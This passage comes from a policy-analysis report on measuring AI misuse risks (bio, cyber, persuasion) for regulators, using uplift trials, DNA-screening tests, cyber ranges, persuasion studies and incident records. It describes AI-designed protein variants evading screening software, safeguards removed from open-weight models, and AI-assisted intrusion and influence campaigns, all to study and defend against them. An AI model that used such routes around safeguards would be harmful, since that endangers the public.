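The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is optimistic because the 29 who chose correctly were probably more careful or able to begin with. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it makes the practical-skill explanation look weaker. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better.

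Work on purely digital tasks suggests the same. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks related to biosecurity. They warn against comparing this number directly with laboratory results, because the tasks are so different. But laboratory projects include digital steps, and a person who fails at one never reaches the manual work. Better digital advice could therefore raise laboratory success without improving manual skill, until manual skill becomes the main obstacle. Nobody knows when that would happen, and repeating the trial with current models is the obvious way to find out.

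### Planning an attack on paper

Developers usually run a cheaper kind of trial in which novices write a plan and experts grade it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind at Amazon, covering hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The researchers decided beforehand who counted as a non-expert, which parts of an attack the plan had to cover, and what would count as material uplift. For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not hold a degree in the subject. The graders did not know which plans had involved AI.

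Some AI-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues could confirm material uplift only for radiological weapons. By their own test, the biological result was negative. Both findings can hold because a model can give expert-level instructions that a novice could also have found online or that do not improve the overall plan. A rule that triggers safeguards when a model reaches "expert-level instruction" would therefore apply in cases where a rule based on uplift would not.

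Gupta and colleagues distinguish between writing a plan with AI from the start and using AI to improve an existing plan. To measure the effect of AI on an existing plan, they had one group write a plan without AI on the first day and revise it with AI on the second. But no group revised its plan without AI. Most plans improve when their writers revise them, so some of any second-day improvement may have come from the extra time.

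Developers may be tempted to treat a small trial as evidence of safety. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices used either the company's new model or Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and that one participant's result was an outlier, but concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The small sample and the outlier were good reasons to draw no conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for this situation. Researchers decide in advance how much uplift would be tolerable, and call the model safe only if the whole confidence interval falls below that level.

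### Screening DNA orders

Experiments on safeguards can be much easier to run, as a test of DNA screening shows. Many companies that make synthetic DNA use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. AI protein design tools can produce a protein that has a different sequence from a dangerous one but may do the same thing, so the software may miss it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, set out to measure how often that happens.

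A Microsoft-led team used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Thousands of them got through the screening software undetected. The team worked entirely on computers and did not make the proteins. They then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to stress-test and improve the software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by co-author Eric Horvitz. In a second test, the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, the trade site GlobalSpec reports.

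This is a strong result by the standards of AI safety because it clearly measures how well a safeguard worked before and after a change. It also holds regardless of which chatbot, if any, the customer used. But nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would work as real proteins, so the remaining danger could be smaller than that figure suggests. A company could also easily raise its catch rate by flagging everything, which would delay a great deal of vaccine research. And the result dates from October 2025, so newer design tools may produce variants that the updated software catches less often.

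The experiment also illustrates a problem with technology-based rules. If a regulator had ordered companies to use a particular screening program early in 2025, they would have had to keep using the flawed version until the rule was next revised. A rule that required companies to catch a given share of test orders would have let them install the update at once.

### Practice attacks on computer networks

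The best cyber evaluations of 2026 use AISI's simulated networks, which models attack without human participants. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a network that an earlier model had failed to solve. Because the network was the same, the improvement must have come from the models or the software that ran them.

This test covers what Vaccaro and colleagues call the AI-alone condition, without the other two. It cannot show how much the model helps a skilled criminal, who may have been able to break in anyway. The gain for an unskilled criminal is easier to judge. Someone who could not attack such a network at all without AI has a baseline performance of zero, so U has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. That person still has to choose a target, get access to a capable model and avoid the police, and a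 practice network tests none of these.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right way to measure capability. To measure the safeguards, testers would need to repeat the same attacks with them switched on and compare the results. If a model completes ten out of ten attacks without safeguards and one out of ten with them, the safeguards stop 90% of attempts under those conditions. A determined attacker will try to get around the safeguards, so testers should try too, for as long as a real attacker plausibly would.

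Running an AI alone is cheap. An attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with closed models, not counting the cost of building the network, whereas Hong's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, enough for about 22,000 such attempts. Testers can therefore do enough runs to estimate success rates precisely, and they can test a new model within days of getting access to it.

### Taking hacking material out of the training data

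Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, as a safeguard that does not rely on blocking requests. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%.

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points. Without it, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than the old one, so Moonshot cancelled only about a sixth of the increase. This is probably because much of hacking consists of ordinary skills, such as reading code, finding errors and writing programs, which a company cannot remove from a model it sells to programmers.

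The reduction also matters less if an attacker can try again. If the score is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, a model that scores 81% has a 1 − 0.19² = 96.4% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, which is higher than the original model's chance with a single attempt. In practice, a model may fail at the same tasks every time, in which case a second attempt would help less, but the safeguard would still only slow down a patient attacker.

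Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so its users can train it further on whatever data Moonshot left out. Researchers have already done something similar with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Chan and colleagues describe how its developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers later trained the model on some of those viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the Covid virus that evade immunity. Removing data is worth doing because it is one of the few safeguards that remain after a model is downloaded, but it does not seem to be enough on its own.

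### Conversations that change opinions

Researchers can study persuasion directly, because trying to change a volunteer's mind about tax policy is legal and fairly harmless. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

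The experimental conditions moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, so experiments with written messages probably understate how persuasive chatbots can be.

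Computing power is an awkward trigger for regulating persuasive models, because using ten times as much in training added only about 1.6 points to their effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI trained the later one differently after the initial run. The team also had a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies from a small open-weight model at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with a leading commercial model. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

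Telling models to pack the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than telling them simply to be as persuasive as possible. It also made them less accurate. The later version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% of the time under other instructions. One of the team's tests suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. A model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may simply result from a model making 25 claims in a conversation instead of ten.

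When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so a 10-point shift in opinion would have shrunk to about 4 points. An even smaller shift can decide a close election, but the experiments measured survey answers about policies, not votes. Participants were also paid, and they spent an average of nine minutes debating politics with a chatbot, which most people don't choose to do.

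None of these figures measures how much AI adds to the persuasion that people already do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) partly fills this gap by testing humans and AI on the same task. Randomly chosen people moved their partner's opinion by 4.7 points, and the AI moved it by 8.2 points more. The best persuaders among ordinary participants, selected through a four-round knockout tournament, managed 7.2 points, which was 5.6 fewer than the AI. By this measure, U is about 2.7 against an average person and 1.8 against a talented one. Cost probably matters more than either ratio, because a campaign could run a million AI conversations at once but could never hire that many talented persuaders.

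### Labels on AI-written messages

A common proposal is to tell people when a message comes from an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They labeled it as the work of an expert AI for some participants and of a human policy expert for others, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect, even though about 95% of the people who saw a label believed it.

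As in the laboratory trial, a non-significant result does not prove that the label has no effect. A reduction of a point or so would be hard to detect with three groups of about 530 people, though a label that halved the message's persuasive effect would almost certainly have been detected. The result also fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found. If a message persuades by supplying facts, readers have little reason to discount it because of who wrote it, unless they think AI gets facts wrong.

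This doesn't apply to every kind of label. A label on a fake recording of a politician undermines the message because listeners learn that the politician never said those words, while a label on a policy argument leaves the argument unchanged. Scams are probably closer to the fake recording, since a victim who knows that the caller's voice is cloned has no reason to send money. But a scammer won't add the label voluntarily, so the phone company or the platform would have to provide the warning.

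### Slow trials and fast releases

Hong's trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, according to METR (2026), and companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way. When the results appeared in February 2026, most of the models in the trial were at least eight months old. Delays are longer in medical research. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial of a medical chatbot tested a model released 21 months earlier. The median for preprints, which are papers posted before journal review, was three months. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, models would improve about 22-fold in 21 months. Such a delay could easily matter in biology as well.

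A trial that settled the question Hong left open would need to be a good deal larger. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 1.64)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The first bracket reflects the usual significance level of 5% and a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, which is the standard that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, each group needs about 525 people, so the trial would need over 1,000, nearly seven times as many as Hong had. Easier tasks would reduce the number, because more people would complete them, but they would also be less like the real thing.

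METR proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so including another model adds little to it once the participants are there. The main constraint is a shortage of people who can run such trials well. METR's proposal also requires that a developer be able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial shows that they are too weak. Developers can't do this for open-weight models after release, so those models would need a trial before release.

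Vaccaro and colleagues suggest saving time by predicting uplift from test scores. Researchers would run a number of trials, work out statistically how uplift rises with scores on standard tests, and then estimate each new model's uplift from its scores alone. The idea is sensible, but there are only a handful of trials to base the formula on, so it could easily be wrong. In 2025, models were already outscoring experts on biology tests, yet they made no significant difference to how many novices in Hong's trial completed the core tasks. The formula would also stop working once models reached the maximum scores on the tests.

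Trials are slowest in biosecurity, which is unfortunate because a mistake there could do the most harm. In persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues completed three large experiments in about five months by recruiting participants online, and repeating one with a new model should take weeks. A practice cyberattack takes even less time.

### Targets that a regulator could set

The experiments suggest several numbers that a performance-based rule could use as targets.

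| Possible target | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous test orders that DNA screening software catches | Regulators could repeat the test whenever design tools improve | Needs a limit on false alarms as well |
| Novices' success in a laboratory with AI help | Closest to the danger itself | Slow, and too imprecise at any affordable size |
| Success in practice attacks with safeguards switched on | Quick, cheap and repeatable | Models outgrow the test, and users of open-weight models can remove safeguards |
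| Change in opinion after a conversation | Precise and fairly cheap | No agreement on how much is too much |
| Share of a chatbot's factual claims that are accurate | Automatic ratings track those of human fact-checkers closely | May leave persuasion as strong as before |

DNA screening is by far the best candidate for controlled experiments. The test is safe, and a failed test points to something an engineer can fix. A regulator would have to keep the test orders secret and replace them regularly, because a company could otherwise tune its software to the known examples.

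For general-purpose models in biosecurity, a limit on uplift would look more scientific than it is. If a law set the limit at U = 2, Hong's result would neither pass nor fail, because the confidence interval includes 2. The ratio also doesn't show the baseline. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5, although the second would create far more successful attackers. A duty to run a trial of a stated quality and act on its results seems more workable, and it belongs with planning duties rather than numerical targets. Regulators could start with reporting. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which none of the developers' published reports met a standard for chemical and biological tests.

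In cyber, a cap on a model's raw hacking ability would also take useful tools from defenders, so a target for safeguards makes more sense. That target would require new practice networks frequently, because regulators learn little about which safeguards work from a test that every model passes or fails. For open-weight models, the regulator would have to assume that the safeguards have been removed.

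Persuasion is measured more precisely than the other two risks, but it has the least usable target for safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues can estimate a shift in opinion to within a point or two, but a 10-point shift could come from a chatbot that explains vaccine evidence correctly or from one that misleads people about an election. A target for accuracy avoids deciding which opinions people should hold. It would probably make chatbots more truthful but not much less persuasive, though truthfulness may be the better aim anyway.

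This comparison offers some support for choosing oversight tools by coherence rather than measurability. If ease of measurement were the right guide, numerical targets would suit persuasion best. The support is limited because these experiments tested models and safeguards, and no regulator has yet tried to enforce any of the targets.

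## What real use and real incidents show

Experiments can show how much AI helps a volunteer, but not how many criminals use it, whom they target or how often ordinary defences stop them. Researchers can learn these things only from real attacks and campaigns. The public record of those is incomplete, because a case enters it only if somebody notices the harm, reports it and recognises that AI played a part. The number of recorded cases is roughly

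N × d × r × a

where N is the true number of AI-assisted cases, d the share that somebody notices, r the share of those that somebody reports, and a the share of reported cases in which investigators recognise AI's role. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in a year, victims notice half of them and report 40% of those, and investigators recognise AI in a tenth of the reports. The record then contains 20 cases. If investigators become twice as good at recognising AI, the next year's record will contain 40, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

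### Twice as many known software flaws

Software makers and researchers list publicly known software flaws in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. On 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Both counts had already passed the 96,000 that experts expected by the end of December, a forecast Greig (2026) reported in *Google* in late September.

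A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to AI tools that search code for flaws. But APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points to other causes, such as organisations clearing old backlogs and people examining open-source projects that nobody had checked closely. Reporting habits also differ between organisations, and Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* uses Linux to illustrate how this distorts the totals. The count therefore depends on how hard people look for flaws as well as how insecure software is, and most of these flaws probably existed before there were AI tools to find them.

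Attackers exploit only a small share of software flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck, or 1,363 entries in its own list of exploited flaws for 2026. Flaws that AI discovered seem to be no more dangerous than others. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, in the first half of the year. A stable share is only partly reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws would still double if the total number of flaws doubled.

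Counts of exploited flaws vary widely by source. Greig reports that Google's researchers counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's figure is almost ten times as high, although it covers only two and a half more months. Google warns that its yearly count of "zero-days", flaws that attackers use before the software maker knows about them, is based on cases that somebody detected and disclosed.

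VulnCheck's own figures are hard to compare from year to year. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that 422 of the flaws published in 2025 were exploited. The newer figure of 1,363 is more than three times as high, but it may include older flaws that attackers first used in 2026.

The evidence on speed is also mixed. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Some of that fall could come from a surge in new flaws, which lowers the average age of the flaws attackers can choose from even if attackers are no faster. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication stayed near 200, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, according to The Next Web.

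The fastest attacks leave defenders very little time, whatever the median. Greig describes a case in which an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

### The repair backlog

A flaw stays useful to attackers until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The best public evidence on repair comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos models. Anthropic reports flaws in open-source software to the maintainers, the programmers (often volunteers) who look after it. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

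| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

VulnCheck (2026) counted only 217 fixes in its critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had reported a further 4,866 flaws to maintainers. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws by VulnCheck's count, compared with 12% by Anthropic's.

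KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. VulnCheck counted entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", whereas the dashboard counts every flaw that maintainers have released a fix for, even if they never replied to the report. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

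Neither percentage fairly measures how fast maintainers work, because so many of the reports were new. Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries after 8 September, less than eight weeks before the count. However, the number marked as fixed rose only from 202 to 217 in those weeks. If maintainers had been working steadily through the older reports, that number should have risen more. Some of the delay may come from record-keeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches.

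People are in short supply at two stages. Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidate vulnerabilities, and Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free scans for maintainers. Projects can also request unreviewed findings, which shifts the checking to their maintainers.

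Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic and rated six as minor. The other nine were still awaiting assessment. One project can't establish an error rate for all of Anthropic's reports, but each false alarm takes time that could have gone into a repair.

KIberblick runs its own small search for flaws and checks every finding before reporting it. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. This suggests that careful reports are easier to act on, though a few well-chosen projects may also be more responsive than the 680 that Anthropic contacted.

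Rules on AI models do little to reduce this backlog. Suppose a group of maintainers can fix 100 flaws a month, and AI raises the number of valid reports from 80 to 200 a month. The backlog then grows by 100 a month. If a rule on models prevented half of the extra reports, the backlog would still grow by 40 a month, and the unreported flaws would stay in the software, where anyone with an open-weight model could find them. Funding maintainers, or requiring companies to help repair the open-source code in their products, would address the shortage directly.

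AI may eventually do much of the repair work, but the early evidence is discouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing how the rest of the program worked, and they often blocked only some of the ways an attacker could exploit it. The researchers deliberately chose complex flaws, and the results may already be out of date because developers have since released stronger models. Users also have to install a patch before it can protect them.

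From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious software flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, instead of 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old limit assumed two researchers were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, whereas different models increasingly do. This is an example of a voluntary rule lagging behind AI development. Anthropic concedes that the shorter deadline may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will supply a patch or workaround where it can and negotiate longer deadlines for flaws that are hard to fix.

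Governments can also set priorities for fixing software flaws. A June 2026 directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, described in KIberblick, bases federal agencies' deadlines on whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Agencies must fix the most urgent flaws within three days. Since attackers exploit so few flaws, prioritizing them well could save far more work than slowing their discovery, and it would be equally useful whether a person or an AI found them.

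### Recognising AI's part in an attack

In May 2026, Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to find an unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool and write working code to exploit it. The code bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls this the first confirmed case of its kind. The group had planned to attack many targets at once, but Google told the software maker, which issued a patch. The Next Web credits this early discovery with preventing the attack, although the criminals' own mistakes probably helped.

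Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, detailed help text and an invented severity score. The inference is convincing, but a more careful group could have removed these traces in minutes. Cases identified this way will therefore over-represent careless attackers. These clues will also become less useful as more programmers write ordinary code with AI.

A model's provider can see much more of how the model is used than outsiders can. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Because Anthropic had records of the sessions, it could estimate that the AI had done 80–90% of the hands-on work. Outsiders have to take much of a report like this on trust, and no provider has such records when an attacker runs an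 open-weight model privately.

Both cases show that attackers used AI, but not how much it helped them, because a single incident has no comparison group. Incident reports are better at showing which methods attackers have adopted, so that defenders know what to prepare for.

### Influence operations and elections

Counting AI-made propaganda is much easier than finding out whether it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, described five campaigns that used its models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, where 6 means it provokes a policy response or violence. The scale measures reach, and a post can reach many people without persuading them.

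In 2025, Anthropic described a more automated operation, in which a commercial service ran more than 100 fake social media accounts and used Claude to decide when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. This suggests that AI makes it cheaper to run many believable accounts, though there is no evidence that these accounts changed anyone's opinions.

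Developers' reports of misuse have a built-in bias, because developers can see only their own customers and describe only the misuse they catch. Developers also have a commercial reason to emphasise campaigns they stopped early.

Reviews of the 2024 elections found less AI-made deception than many had feared. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the UK, French and European Parliament elections. They found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the US result, but said too little data was available to be sure. US intelligence agencies judged in September 2024 that AI was speeding up foreign influence operations without transforming them.

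A count of deepfakes can overstate how much deception took place. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from that period and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

These reviews mostly covered public content that people could identify as AI-made. AI-written text usually has no visible mark, and private conversations with chatbots don't appear in public posts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversation was also more persuasive than a written message, so the reviews may have missed the most effective use of AI. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than today's.

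An effect on votes could be real but too small to detect. Suppose 5% of voters encounter a campaign and it changes the votes of 2% of them. The campaign then changes 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of all votes, enough to decide a very close election. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, 30 times as large as that effect. This is partly why people still dispute whether Slovakia's fake recording changed votes, and more reports of similar recordings would not settle the question.

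Governments sometimes act against an influence campaign without knowing how much effect it had. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The court had no reliable estimate of how many votes the campaign had changed, and AI's part in it was unclear. A rule can also forbid conduct, such as running networks of fake accounts, without anyone knowing its effect. Incident reports can then show how often people break the rule, but not whether it protects voters' opinions.

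### What an empty biosecurity record means

There is no publicly confirmed biological attack in which AI gave the attacker material help. This is good news, but weak evidence that the risk is low. Capable chatbots have been widely available for about four years. If the chance of an AI-assisted attack is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none in four years is

(1 − p)⁴

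If the annual risk of an attack is 1%, the chance of four years without one is 96%. If the annual risk is 0.1%, the chance is 99.6%. Four quiet years therefore hardly help researchers distinguish between these two risks, although the expected harm differs tenfold. Even an annual risk of 50% would leave about a 6% chance of four years without an attack. To rule out an annual risk of 1% with the usual 95% confidence, researchers would need almost 300 years without an attack, during which neither AI nor the attackers changed.

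Some incidents may also be missing from the record because no one recognised them. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials first blamed food handlers, and the contamination was found to be deliberate only about a year later. In 1993, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo, but it was a harmless vaccine strain, and neighbours noticed only a bad smell. Scientists confirmed what it was years later. If a chatbot advised someone on a similar failed attack today, the public might never hear of it.

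Even after a successful attack, regulators might not learn much in time to act on it. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the US in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it held responsible. Investigators of an AI-assisted attack would also have to find the attacker's conversations with the model and judge whether its advice had mattered. By then, a more capable model might have been publicly available to download for years.

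Regulators can learn more from smaller warning signs. DNA companies can count suspicious orders, developers can count accounts they block for seeking help with weapons, and health agencies can investigate unusual outbreaks. These signs are ambiguous because many people who order or ask about dangerous organisms are legitimate scientists. A rise in blocked accounts could mean more would-be attackers, more biology students or a stricter filter. Regulators would need follow-up investigations as well as totals, and they would still depend on laboratory trials and screening tests to judge how dangerous the models are.

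### When rules can learn from incidents

Society can learn from incidents when they are frequent, visible and small enough to tolerate some in the meantime. Crashes of automated cars broadly meet these conditions, and so do most cyberattacks. Regulators could use reports of exploited flaws to shorten repair deadlines or direct money to overloaded projects. They would also need to record how investigators found each case, so that they don't mistake better detection for more attacks. When reports ask about AI's role, regulators would need to accept "unknown" as an answer.

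A cyberattack that could shut down a power grid or a group of hospitals needs the same kind of oversight as biosecurity risks, because even the first one may do unacceptable harm. For both, overseers need evidence from tests before harm occurs. Incident reports are still useful afterwards, mainly for finding out which safeguards failed.

Victims of voice-cloning scams usually discover the loss, and banks can record it, so rules against these scams can improve as reports come in. Reports can also expose hidden political persuasion campaigns, but only experiments and data from the chatbot companies can show whether opinions changed.

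These differences come more from how often and how visibly harm occurs than from how fast a domain develops. Coherence matters earlier, because a reporting duty must first specify what to report. Without a shared definition of manipulation, a regulator could not add together the totals that companies sent.

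## Expert estimates and forecasts

Regulators who want to know the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic have to ask experts, because it cannot be estimated from incident records or safe experiments. Researchers have careful methods for collecting expert estimates, but their results range from a fraction of a percent to more than 20%, partly because they ask different questions.

### A panel of 272 experts

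In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round they see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The researchers found them through their own database, professional networks, nominations by colleagues and a public self-nomination form.

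The panel rated 24 categories of AI risk, though each expert estimated severity only for categories in which they claimed expertise. For each category, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 categories. If companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the estimate was still above 10% for five categories and above 5% for all 24.

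No category corresponds exactly to biosecurity, cyber or persuasion. These are the nearest ones among the five that the panel rated most severe:

| Category | What it includes | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Deliberate use of AI for malware, biological weapons and other weapons | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
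| Dangerous capabilities | AI skill at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and deception, whether or not anyone intends harm | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| False information | Errors that AI spreads inadvertently | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Biological weapons and malware are in the same category, so the 21% could mostly reflect fear of either one. Deliberate persuasion falls mainly under the disinformation and fraud categories, which also ended up between 5% and 10% with mitigation. When panellists picked their three greatest worries from the whole list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, and 22.1% included disinformation and influence.

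The panel held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) most responsible for nearly every risk, and considered users and the public most vulnerable. This gives some support to a uniform duty on developers. But one panellist, commenting on the information ecosystem, argued that developers can do little at the model stage and that whoever offers the chatbot to the public can do more, for example by limiting vulnerable people's access. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which remedies would work, so their ratings are some evidence of whom to regulate, but not of which tool to use.

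### One scale for many kinds of harm

Some panellists thought the catastrophe had already happened. One wrote that losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks far exceed "$20b per year", apparently dividing the $100 billion threshold by five years, and another comment made the same point about AI-assisted financial scams. Someone who adds up ordinary losses in this way will consider a catastrophe almost certain, and so will give a much higher probability than someone who imagines a single attack that cuts off power in several countries.

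Averaging the two kinds of answer can produce a number that no panelist believes. If a fifth of the panel added up ordinary losses and answered 90%, while the rest imagined a single attack and answered 4%, the average would be 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 4 = 21.2%, almost exactly the published figure.

The thresholds for money and deaths are also far from equivalent. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths would equal more than $8 trillion, over 80 times the financial threshold. Cyber risks, where the harm is mostly financial, can therefore count as catastrophic much more easily than epidemics. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that a single scale for 24 risks has to be imprecise.

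The mitigation scenario was deliberately short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another strict licensing. The fall from 21% to 12% is therefore not an estimate of any particular policy's effect.

The choice of panel may have pushed the estimates up. Only 20% of the 826 people the researchers invited, directly or through colleagues, completed the survey, and those who did may worry about AI more than those who didn't. Each panellist rated their own speciality, which they may have chosen because it worried them.

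### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

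A constant annual risk of 0.3% gives a 1.5% chance of at least one such epidemic over five years, and an annual risk of 1.5% gives a 7.3% chance. Both are well below the Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, even though 100,000 deaths is a lower threshold than a million. Cyberattacks and other weapons may account for much of the difference. The Delphi figure is also a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the epidemic figures are medians.

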